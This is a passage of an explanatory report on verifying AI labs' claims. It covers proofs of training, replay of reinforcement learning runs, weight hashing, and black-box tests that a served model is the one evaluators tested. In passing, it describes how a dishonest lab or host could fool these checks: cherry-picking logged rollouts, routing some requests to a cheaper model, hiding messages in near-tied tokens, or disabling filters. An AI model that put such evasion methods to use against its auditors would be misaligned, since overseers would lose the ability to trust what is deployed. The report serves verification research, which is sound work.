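If the lab had written 51 instead of 50, the second line would end in 145. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this check takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than repeating the matrix multiplication. In a zero-knowledge proof, the lab hides the matrices behind commitments and proves that the committed numbers would pass similar checks.

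For one training step, the lab would prove a statement like this, where T is the step and the three hashes are public:

"I know a training state w and a batch b such that H(w) = h_t, H(b) = h_b and H(T(w, b)) = h_{t+1}."

Customers, regulators and rival states could all check the same proof without trusting an auditor or a chip maker.

The shortcut needs exact arithmetic. A(Br) and Cr add the same products in different orders, so rounding on a GPU could make an honest lab fail the check. Most researchers have avoided this by converting the model to whole numbers first, but then they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this for a model's answers but not for training, where the point is to prove what the machines computed.

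### What researchers have proved so far

*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. The proof took less than a second per batch for a network with 10 million weights, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). For language models, researchers began by proving that a model had computed its answers correctly, since answers require no backward pass. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly.

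*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to LoRA fine-tuning, which changes only a small set of added weights. The system, now called VeriLoRA, proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for a single step. This reportedly takes about 250 seconds a step for a model with 13 billion weights.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, repeated the measurement with texts of 2,048 tokens and got 327 seconds. For a model with 7 billion weights, the proof took between 5,000 and 11,000 times as long as the training step itself, compared with the roughly 1,000 times reported originally. Wang also worked on VeriLoRA, so bias against it is unlikely to explain the slower result. Much of the work is accounting for every intermediate value. One step on the smaller model uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the software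 handles one layer at a time.

At 327 seconds a step, proving 1,000 steps would take nearly four days on one GPU. A company that fine-tunes models with LoRA might accept that delay. Pretraining changes every weight over hundreds of thousands of steps. Baker and colleagues reported an earlier estimate of a 500,000-fold overhead, which would make proving a pretraining run infeasible for anyone.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids that overhead because it doesn't prove how the model was trained. The lab commits to the finished weights and proves how well they predict texts that the auditor chooses. The proving time doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens, proving the operations that the system covers took 131 seconds. An auditor could choose documents about nerve agents and see whether the model predicts them suspiciously well. But a good score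 might also come from training on ordinary chemistry textbooks, so it would be a reason to investigate rather than proof that the lab had lied.

Labs also want to hide their training procedures. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability* points out that proofs of training can hide the data but generally not the procedure, because the verifier needs the procedure to check the proof.

### The June 2026 design

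Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a lab could hide its methods as well as its data and weights, and for far less than the 500,000-fold estimate. They would prove only random samples of the run, in the GPUs' own rounded arithmetic:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the dataset, the recipe and the starting weights. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the trainer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the recipe.
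2. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means about 35 gigabytes a step.
3. Meanwhile, network taps on the cables between servers hash the data that pass through.
4. The auditor signs the end of the log, then reveals a random seed that it had committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers to check.
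5. The trainer re-runs the chosen steps in private and feeds the results to a public proof program. The program checks them against the hashes and the taps' records, and checks that the arithmetic is right down to the rounding.
6. The auditor receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop can check in milliseconds.

Suppose a server multiplies the inputs (2, −1) by the weights (3, 4), gets 2, and sends the result to another server. The trainer proves that the inputs and weights match the hashes in the log, that 2 × 3 + (−1) × 4 = 2, and that a 2 appears in the right place in the message the tap recorded. The auditor sees none of these numbers. To fake the log, a trainer would also have had to send matching traffic while the tap was recording.

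Most of the saving comes from checking only 4,605 randomly chosen numbers in each large matrix multiplication, which reduces the work about 82,000-fold. If 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about 10^−20. Proving one full step of a run like Llama's would still take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, so most checks would cover a single operation, for about $12 or less.

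The trainer can also commit in advance to claims about the run, such as a limit on total computing or on the share of documents that a public classifier flags. The program would estimate that share from a sample. If it checked 30,000 random documents and found none about nerve agents, the auditor could be 95% confident that such documents made up less than 0.01% of the dataset. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain up to 100,000 of them.

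### Testing the estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the trainer's costs to rise by 2–10% and a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. The 2–10% combines the determinism overhead they measured with an estimated 0.5–1.5% for hashing. But they based the hashing estimate on better software than they have, and their trial version added 1.6–3.3%. Using the trial figure instead and adding the possible 6–10% for tensor parallelism brings the total to about 9–22%.

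Better software could well bring the overhead down again, and labs' cooperation may depend on that. Shavit argues that trainers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%, and that very strict demands can make a state less likely to comply with an arms-control agreement.

The cost of the auditor's checks depends on the claim. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues budget $326,000 to check a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, which pays for many small checks and ten full steps. Checking a compute limit would cost less, perhaps $15,000 to $25,000, because secretly using a larger model or much more data would leave traces almost everywhere. Claims about training data are harder to check. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million and still have only a 1% chance of catching a single poisoned step.

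They list thirteen open problems:

| Area | What somebody still has to do | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Prove a full backward pass; find a shortcut for rounded arithmetic; make each proved operation cheaper | The design fails without the first. The other two would lower the cost. |
| Repeatable arithmetic | Speed up deterministic attention; describe exactly how each type of chip calculates | Attention accounts for most of the trainer's overhead, and each type of chip needs its own rules. |
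| Independent evidence | Build a fast, open network tap; match network traffic to the log; observe traffic inside servers; tell faulty chips from cheating | Without these, the auditor relies partly on the trainer's own record. |
| Other kinds of training | Cover models with experts, reinforcement learning, and runs across several data centres | The design covers none of them yet. |
| Tools | Translate ordinary training code into the design's recipe format | Mistakes here would make honest trainers fail. |

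The backward pass is the greatest risk. Nobody has proved that one was computed correctly for a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. The first target is a model with a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol.

The network taps don't exist yet either. A fast link between servers carries 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second, while NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card can hash only about 10 gigabytes a second. In their November review, Xia and colleagues knew of no published design for a device that commits to a model's values as they cross the network. The auditor would also have to interpret the traffic, which is difficult because NVIDIA's communication software arranges the numbers differently depending on its settings and often sends partial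 sums that don't appear in the log.

Even a perfect tap would miss what happens inside a server, including the partial results GPUs exchange in tensor parallelism. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using enclaves on the GPUs to hash this traffic, but the verifier would then have to trust the chipmaker again.

Mixture-of-experts models need further proofs because the choice of expert depends on the data. The trainer would have to commit to every choice and prove that it followed from the router's scores. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's largest open models already use experts, so by 2029 few frontier labs may still train the dense models that the design targets first. When a run spans several data centres, different parties may control the links between them, and the auditor would have to combine records from taps in all of those places.

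If the backward pass can be proved at all, the 36 months therefore look plausible for demonstrating a compute limit on the pretraining of a model that isn't a mixture of experts, but much too short for most claims about safety training. In reinforcement learning, the trainer would have to commit to the random seed behind every rollout and prove that the model generated that rollout. If a second model scored the rollouts, its training history would need to be verified too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would start with mathematics and programming, where a simple program can mark the answers. Safety fine-tuning usually relies on the judgement of people or other models, so it would probably be among the last kinds of training the design could cover.

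## Can safety fine-tuning be replayed and checked?

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude AI models, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants them to have. Anthropic said in an accompanying post that it uses the document "at various stages of the training process". Claude also uses the constitution to generate training data, including example conversations, answers that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible answers.

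Outsiders have a little independent evidence for the claim. In late 2025 Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values, which Anthropic had not yet published. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that the text was not part of Claude's system prompt, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed its use in training. But reciting a document only shows that the text was somewhere in the model's training data. Anthropic might have used it to grade millions of answers, or just included it among the documents Claude was trained on. Anthropic itself asks readers to remember the "gap between intention and reality", and notes that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

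### The records behind the claim

To test a claim like this, a verifier would need the lab to commit to the following records in advance.

| Record | What the verifier could do with it |
|---|---|
| Starting weights and optimizer values | Begin a replay |
| Every version of the constitution that training used | Compare it with the published text |
| Prompts, and the rule for choosing them | See which situations the training covered |
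| Written examples, and the hash of any model that wrote them | Read them, and repeat the fine-tuning |
| Graders, including their instructions, programs and reward models | Score a sample of answers again |
| Human ratings | Check who signed them, and ask other people to rate the same answers |
| Rollouts, including what each tool returned | Repeat the weight updates |
| Settings, seeds and software versions | Make the replay match |
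| The order of stages, with a hash of the weights between them | Look for gaps |

(A reward model is a second model that learns from human preferences to score answers.)

Claude wrote and ranked some of the data, so a verifier would need to know which version of Claude did this. That version has its own training history, which would need records too. At some point the verifier has to accept an earlier model without checking how it was trained, and record only its hash.

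Fine-tuning on written examples is much easier to repeat than reinforcement learning. ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues, has repeated steps of this fine-tuning exactly, and VeriLoRA and AFTUNE check the same kind of training without revealing the weights.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

A rounding error that slightly changes the weights during reinforcement learning can also change the next batch of text, because the model generates that text. In pretraining, the next batch stays the same.

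Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a model can answer the same prompt differently even when it always chooses its most likely next token. The AI company asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times this way and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The main cause was the varying load on the server, which changes how many requests the GPU handles together. In training, a grader might score two such answers differently, which would change the next update to the weights.

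Labs also tend to use two programs that don't quite agree. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts quickly, and separate training software updates the weights. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two assign different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical, because they use different kernels and number formats. Many training methods correct for this by multiplying each token's contribution by a ratio:

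r = p_trainer / p_engine

If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the trainer gives it 0.30, the correction gives that token 20% more weight. When Thinking Machines Lab left out the correction, the model's scores collapsed partway through the run.

Rollouts also finish out of order. One answer may take seconds and another an hour, so large runs don't wait for the slowest. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a group of rollouts that starts with the weights of step N may finish at step N + k. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for reinforcement learning on very large models, reports a run on GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion weights. The weights that generated the rollouts in that run were on average 1.7 steps behind the trainer's. Finished rollouts go into a buffer, and the lab keeps, retries or discards them according to its rules. The contents of each batch therefore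 depend partly on timing. More exact arithmetic wouldn't remove this lag. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) treats lag and rounding as separate problems, and cites evidence that corrections for lag can fail to fix problems caused by rounding.

Tools add further variation. In *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a June 2026 guide to the open-source training software verl, Hu, Huang and colleagues explain how to make two runs match bit for bit, but their method works only when the model gives a single answer to each prompt. If the model works through a task in several turns and calls tools, the tools take a different time on each run, so requests reach the engine in a different order. Part of this looks fixable, because verl's random seed depends on which copy of the model handles a request, and developers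 could tie it to the request instead. But a lab can't stop a website from changing between runs, and a person may score the same answer differently the second time.

### Making the answers repeat

Thinking Machines Lab dealt with the effect of server load by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests share the GPU. In attention, ordinary software might split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 when the GPU has spare capacity, but leave it whole when the GPU is busy. The new kernels always split it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

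LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reduced the computation the method needs and extended it to whole training runs. Reinforcement learning needs varied answers from the model, so SGLang computes each random choice from a seed, and the same prompt and seed always produce the same answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-8B, using the training software slime, gave identical curves. slime's *Reproducibility* gives the settings for repeating a run on a model with half a billion weights. At first the method didn't work for mixture-of-experts models, or when more than two GPUs shared a matrix multiplication, but SGLang's examples now include a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights.

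Batch-invariant kernels don't help when the number of GPUs changes, and in reinforcement learning it usually does. The engine often splits each matrix multiplication among several GPUs, while the trainer may keep it on one. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, solved this with tree-based invariant kernels, which always add in the same pairs. For eight numbers the order is

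((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

One GPU can do all of this. Two GPUs can each take one half and then add their totals, and four can each take one pair. In each case, every addition has the same inputs, so it rounds the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems with twelve combinations of GPU count and batch size. Ordinary software gave twelve different answers to each problem, batch-invariant kernels alone gave about eight, and tree-based kernels gave one. In a small reinforcement learning run using the tree-based kernels, the inference engine on four GPUs and the trainer computed identical probabilities. The trained model solved 73% of school mathematics problems on its first attempt, compared with 60% after a run with ordinary arithmetic. If that improvement holds for larger models, labs will have a reason beyond verification to adopt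 exact matching.

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes another engine matched to a trainer, but the two programs took turns on a single machine. It acknowledges that large runs rarely work this way.

| Method | What matched bit for bit | Largest test | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels, Thinking Machines Lab | Repeated answers under varying load | 235 billion weights (timed on 8 billion) | Generation took 62% longer |
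| SGLang and slime, LMSYS | Two reinforcement learning runs | 8 billion | Generation took 34% longer on average |
| verl, Hu and colleagues | Two runs with single answers | The published test uses 0.5 billion | 10–30% lower throughput, and lower still with a reward model |
| Tree-based kernels, Zhang and colleagues | Engine and trainer, on different numbers of GPUs | 1.7 billion in training, 32 billion for answers alone | Generation took 22–63% longer |
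| vLLM and TorchTitan | Engine and trainer | 1.7 billion | Training took 2.4 times as long |

Reward models add so much overhead in verl because the software has to run them on one answer at a time. Hu and colleagues advise leaving full determinism off in production training. The overheads will probably fall, but nobody has reported an exactly repeatable reinforcement learning run anywhere near frontier scale. DeepSeek's deterministic software for V4 shows that a frontier developer can make its arithmetic repeatable, but timing and tools can still make runs differ.

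### Treating rollouts as data

A lab can avoid most of these difficulties if it doesn't try to generate the same rollouts twice. It could save the ones it got, commit to them, and let an auditor repeat only the weight updates. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, were studying what models learn rather than designing an audit, but they point out that replaying saved rollouts from the same starting model would reproduce a run exactly if the updates were deterministic. Nobody has tested this as an audit, so the procedure below is an inference from their work and from existing training software:

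1. For every update, the lab saves the tokens of each rollout, its score, the engine's probabilities, and the version of the weights that produced it.
2. The lab adds a hash of this batch to a sealed log, with a hash of the training state after the update.
3. The auditor loads the state before the update, gives the saved batch to the same training software, and compares the hashes.

The saved tokens include whatever the model read, so it no longer matters when a rollout finished or whether a website has changed since. Miles already keeps most of what the auditor would need. It stores the exact tokens instead of text, because converting text back into tokens can produce different ones. It can also record which experts the engine chose for each token and make the trainer use the same ones.

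The replay has to be exact. Sheng and colleagues saved the rollouts from a 1,000-step run on a model with 1.7 billion weights, then replayed the updates without forcing the arithmetic to match. The replayed model's score on a mathematics test rose, then fell almost to zero by step 100. With a standard correction, its score kept up with the original's until about step 600, then also fell sharply.

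Their explanation starts from the training rule, which makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

score of the answer − average score

Subtracting the average has no net effect while a model trains on its own answers. Once a replayed copy differs slightly from the model that wrote the answers, the subtraction no longer cancels out and pushes the copy further from the original. An auditor who replays a few steps from a checkpoint would see much less drift, but a long, approximate replay can produce a useless model even if the lab was honest.

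A matching replay would prove that the logged rollouts and scores turned one set of weights into the next. It would not show whether the stated model wrote the rollouts, the tools returned the logged results, or the stated grader gave the scores. A lab could write an answer by hand, log it as a rollout and give it the top score, and the hashes would still match. The lab could also misreport the engine's probabilities, which affect how much each token counts.

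### Checking where the rollouts came from

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of this problem. The project used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion weights, and let anyone contribute rollouts generated on their own computers. Some contributors might have used a smaller model to save money, so each had to submit fingerprints of the model's internal values, computed after every 32 tokens. A checker with the right weights can recompute these values for a whole rollout at once, up to 100 times faster than the contributor could generate it. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%, and the check tolerates ordinary rounding differences between GPUs.

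The project also checked how each contributor chose tokens. A contributor could have a small model write an answer and then run the large model over it to get valid fingerprints, but the text would contain too many tokens to which the large model assigns low probability. A formula assigned each contributor's prompts based on their address and the step number, so they couldn't pick easy ones.

The same checks would help against a dishonest lab, but they were designed for INTELLECT-2, where the organisers controlled the training and needed to catch dishonest contributors. An auditor has to consider that the organisers themselves may be cheating. A lab could generate 1,000 genuine answers to a prompt and log only the eight it liked, each of which would pass the fingerprint check. This selection can matter even when every answer looks harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites research in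 which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakened a model's safeguards because the researchers had picked examples that produced internal values in the model similar to those produced by harmful ones.

Repeatable generation would close this gap. If the random seed for each rollout came from a formula fixed before training, only one output would be valid for each prompt and set of weights. The auditor could regenerate a few rollouts and compare every token. The slow kernels would then be worth the lost speed even for a lab that never intends to repeat a whole run.

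How well an auditor can check the scores depends on who or what gave them. A program that tests computer code should give the same result again if the lab kept the program and the files it ran on. An auditor who has a reward model's weights can use it to rescore an answer. The same is true of a model that grades against a constitution, if the lab also saved the model's instructions. For human ratings, the auditor can ask new people to rate a sample and look for large differences. Tool results are harder to check, because a saved copy of a web page shows only what the lab recorded, unless an outside archive has a copy from the same day.

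Without logs, an auditor can learn only a little from the finished weights. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with an earlier checkpoint to infer which prompts the lab used. The method works best for prompts on which training clearly improved the model. It also assumes that tasks have objectively correct answers, as in mathematics, and most safety training tasks don't.

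The logs also need as much protection as the weights. Sheng and colleagues trained the original base model to imitate the saved rollouts, without any scores. Training the model with 1.7 billion weights on only the last of 1,000 batches, which contained 4,096 rollouts, brought it within one percentage point of the finished model on each of three tests. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches. An auditor who took home one late batch might therefore be able to reproduce most of the run's gains, so the replay should happen on the lab's premises.

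### An unbroken chain from base model to release

Even a perfect record of safety training is weak evidence about the released model if the lab trained it further afterwards. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that models trained to refuse harmful requests often lose much of that resistance after fine-tuning, even on harmless data, and cites cases in which as few as 100 examples caused most of the loss. At 500 tokens each, those examples would total 50,000 tokens, and a lab could easily leave such a small run out of its records as a minor fix.

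Training meant to improve a model in another way can also weaken its safeguards. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that training a model to make fewer false statements can weaken its refusals, because some attention heads are involved in both.

The order of the training data matters as well as its content. In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues had copies of a base model imitate the same saved rollouts in different orders. The copy trained in the original order followed the first model's progress. The copy trained in reverse order improved from about 57% to 70% on a mathematics test within 100 updates, while it was learning from the latest rollouts, then fell back to about 57% as it reached the early ones.

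The chain of hashes therefore has to cover every stage from the base model to the release, including stages unrelated to safety, such as training on code, and any averaging or compression of the weights. A lab could also change the model's behaviour with a small file of add-on weights, without changing the hash of the main weights, so the final hash has to cover both. For example, LMSYS reports that the extra weights for LoRA training of GLM-5.2 take up 212 megabytes, about 0.014% of the size of the model.

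### How big would the log be?

The GLM-5.2 run gives realistic numbers for an estimate. It had 100 steps, with 64 rollouts in each batch and at most 65,000 tokens in each rollout, which makes no more than

100 × 64 × 65,000 = 416 million tokens

Suppose the lab stores four bytes for each token and four for its probability, and the model sends each token to eight experts in each of 75 layers, with each choice taking one byte to record. LMSYS doesn't give the routing figures, so they are assumptions. A full set of weights takes two bytes per weight, and a full training state takes about twelve.

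| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and probabilities | 416 million × 8 bytes | 3.3 gigabytes |
| Expert choices | 416 million × 600 bytes | 250 gigabytes |
| Scores, seeds and hashes | 6,400 rollouts × 1 kilobyte | 6 megabytes |
| Starting weights | 744 billion × 2 bytes | 1.5 terabytes |
| Ten full checkpoints | 10 × 744 billion × 12 bytes | 89 terabytes |

The rollouts would fit on a cheap memory stick, but copies of any software and files that the tools used would need additional storage. The lab could leave out the expert choices if the engine and the trainer always chose the same experts.

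Checkpoints take up nearly all the storage space, but the auditor may not need them. The training took seven and a half hours, at about four and a half minutes a step, and only 32 of the 64 GPUs were updating weights. An auditor with the same 32 GPUs could start from the original weights and a fresh optimizer and replay every update in order in about a working day. The replay would also recreate each version of the weights, which the auditor could use to check the rollouts. For a run of this size, the auditor wouldn't have to rely on sampling.

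A frontier lab's reinforcement learning may be thousands of times larger. Under the same assumptions, a trillion tokens would require 8 terabytes of storage for tokens and probabilities and 600 terabytes for expert choices. That is still far less than the 49 petabytes of checkpoints estimated earlier for a pretraining run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B. But replaying every update would take much more compute, so the auditor might replay all of the final safety stages and whatever came after them, and only a sample of the rest.

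## How can a user tell that the model being served is the one that was tested?

A user of a closed model can't yet tell. Tests through the public interface can reveal that something has changed since an earlier check, but only someone with the weights can confirm that a served model is the one evaluators tested.

A lab could show an auditor that it serves the model that was tested even if it couldn't repeat a single training step. A file's hash doesn't depend on how its contents were produced, and running a finished model involves no training data, gradients or optimizer values. Recomputing one answer takes seconds or minutes, while repeating a training run takes months.

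### Weights, settings and safeguards

A served model can differ from the tested one in its weights, in the settings and number format used to run them, or in the safeguards around them. All three have happened. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a quite different one with 14 billion, a switch it announced in a public changelog. In 2025, a bug in Anthropic's serving software stopped Claude from choosing its most likely next token, so it sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that the bug went undetected for weeks. Three times that year, xAI's Grok ran on X with altered system prompts, which the company blamed on rogue employees and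 a bad update.

Claude Fable 5 shows how much safeguards can matter. Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that hand some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards cover certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and says the safeguards leave Fable 5 with no such unique ability. Both products would presumably have the same weight hash, so a customer couldn't use it to tell which one had answered.

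The safeguards also complicate test scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 four points ahead of Opus 4.8 on its main index, but *Behold Mythos!* explains that it tested Fable "with fallback", so the score measures two models working together. Users see a message when the weaker model takes over, but at launch Anthropic altered Fable's answers to suspected distillation requests without notice. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that researchers objected that this could distort evaluations, and that Anthropic apologised and made the fallback visible. When Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5, it added a classifier that flags harmless coding requests more often. Evaluations from launch week therefore tested the model with safeguards that have since changed, though it is still called Fable 5.

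A dispute before the US midterm elections raised the same problem. The Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on voting questions for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). For example, it gave voter registration deadlines in one Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. According to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because answers don't normally come with a record of which safeguards were running.

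### Comparing the files

Anyone who has the weight files can quickly check whether they are the ones that were tested. The evaluator hashes every weight file at the time of the test and publishes the hashes, and the auditor later hashes the files on the company's server and compares the results. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. Someone who downloads an open model can then confirm that the files are complete and unaltered, and that they come from whoever holds the signing key.

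Compression makes it harder to check that the served model is the one that was tested. If the evaluators tested 16-bit weights and the company serves a 4-bit version, the hashes will differ even if nobody has cheated. The company could give the auditor both versions and the compression program, and the auditor could repeat the compression, which takes far less computation than repeating any training. Testing the compressed version directly would be better, because compression can change how a model behaves.

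Hashing the files on a disk also doesn't show which weights the GPUs are using. To check that, the auditor needs either secure hardware that signs a record of what the machine loaded or a way to test the model's answers.

### Testing through the interface

A user who has a trusted copy of an open model can compare its answers with those of a company that claims to serve it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do it like this:

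1. They take 100 prompts from real conversations, so that the company can't easily recognise a test. They send each one to the company once and to the local copy 100 times.
2. They score every answer by how unlikely its words are according to the local copy.
3. For each prompt, they work out what share of the local answers score lower than the company's. If 73 of the 100 do, the share is 0.73.
4. If the two models are the same, the 100 shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, a standard statistical test rejects the match.

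The test is set so that an honest company would fail it 5% of the time. The rate at which it catches dishonest companies is an average over simulations in which companies swapped anywhere from none to all of their answers. The table gives the range of this rate across the models tried.

| What the company secretly did | Average chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 39–64% |
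| Compressed the weights to 8 bits | 5–13% |
| Added a hidden instruction that weakens the safeguards | 86–90% |

For two of the three models, the test flagged 8-bit compression no more often than it would flag an honest company. It did better at finding hidden instructions, which matter more for safety. Zhu and colleagues also tried it on companies serving open models. For a small Llama model, two companies' answers failed in at least 96% of repeated trials, while the same model on a different type of GPU failed in about 9%. A failure shows only that the answers differ, and the company may have used other settings without meaning to deceive anyone.

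This test does not work for a closed model, because the user has no trusted copy. Chauvin and colleagues instead compare a model's current answers with its past ones. The temperature setting controls how random the answers are, and at the lowest temperature a model should always output its most likely next token. For a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied for most likely that tiny rounding differences decide between them, so the output varies between the two. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, after which the model always outputs the same token.

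The tester finds such prompts by trying many very short ones three times each and keeping those that get different replies. They then ask each of these 50 times to set a baseline. Suppose a prompt gets "A" half the time and "B" half the time, and the tester later asks it n more times. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that all n replies are the same, which would raise a false alarm, is

2 × (1/2)^n

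Suppose the tested model is equally likely to reply "A" or "B" to a prompt. If the model has changed and now always says "A", the tester will notice at once that "B" is missing. But an unchanged model also has a 25% chance of giving the same reply three times in a row, and a 0.2% chance of giving it ten times. A single prompt asked three times would therefore raise too many false alarms, so Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts, ask each three times, and average the differences from the baseline. A full check takes 15 requests with one-token replies.

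They tried this on nine open models with up to 9 billion weights, which they had altered by varying amounts. Given one altered and one unaltered model, the test rated the altered one as more suspicious about 90% of the time. It did so 87% of the time even when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning. They then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including the switch at Together AI. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents a year per service.

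Changes like these seem to be common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 services for over four months using the probabilities that some companies return with each token. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models, and none at OpenAI. Their method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 may not have been changes to the weights. When they asked four companies about earlier cases, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

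A customer who starts monitoring in December can't tell whether the model had already changed since an evaluation in October. An evaluator could help by recording the baseline on the day of the safety test, through the interface customers use. They would have to keep the prompts secret, because a dishonest company could otherwise store the right replies. Such a company could also make a change harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, a trick that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines.

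Tests like this can also miss changes to safeguards. A one-letter prompt will never trigger a filter for dangerous chemistry, so a company could switch the filter off without affecting the test result. To monitor Fable 5's safeguards, a tester would have to send requests that should trigger them and check whether the fallback message still appears.

### Recomputing logged answers

Someone with the weights can check individual answers by feeding the logged question and answer through a trusted copy of the model, much as INTELLECT-2's checkers did with rollouts. It is hard to tell whether a small mismatch is a rounding difference or a sign of cheating.

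Karvonen and colleagues narrow this down by making the company use a random seed that the checker also knows. Many serving programs choose each token by computing

z_i = l_i + T g_i

where l_i is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and g_i is a random number that depends on the seed. The program picks the token with the highest z. With the same seed, the company and the checker chose the same token more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the checker looks at the gap between its own best token and the company's. Suppose the checker gets 5.30 for "Queens", 5.25 for "New York" and 1.60 for "Boston". If the company's answer says "New York", rounding could easily explain it. If it says "Boston", rounding almost certainly can't.

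Averaging these gaps over 300 tokens, about a page of text, distinguished 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest answers came from several types of GPU, the test sometimes failed to detect that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0.

Users of open models can try a simpler version today by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the seed irrelevant. But a dishonest company could run the right model only for those requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

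Any tolerance leaves a dishonest company some freedom. It could hide messages in its choice between nearly tied tokens, or do secret extra work on the same GPUs and pass off the effect on the answers as rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a June paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore asks whether a checker can match a served model's calculations to the last bit. Cankaya found that standard serving software, with no special settings, usually gives identical results if the company records five things:

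- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights, in the number format used for serving;
- how the company divided the model among GPUs;
- the version of every piece of software;
- how many requests the GPU handled together at each step.

The last item explains why Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers to one question. Batch-invariant kernels remove the effect of the number of requests processed together, but recording that number also works and doesn't slow the model. Recording it may even be better for an inspector, because if a company secretly ran extra requests alongside the declared ones, differences in rounding could reveal them with ordinary kernels but not with batch-invariant ones.

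The checker doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. On a model with 4 billion weights, it reproduced the calculations of the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In one test of the attention calculations, none of 71 million intermediate values differed.

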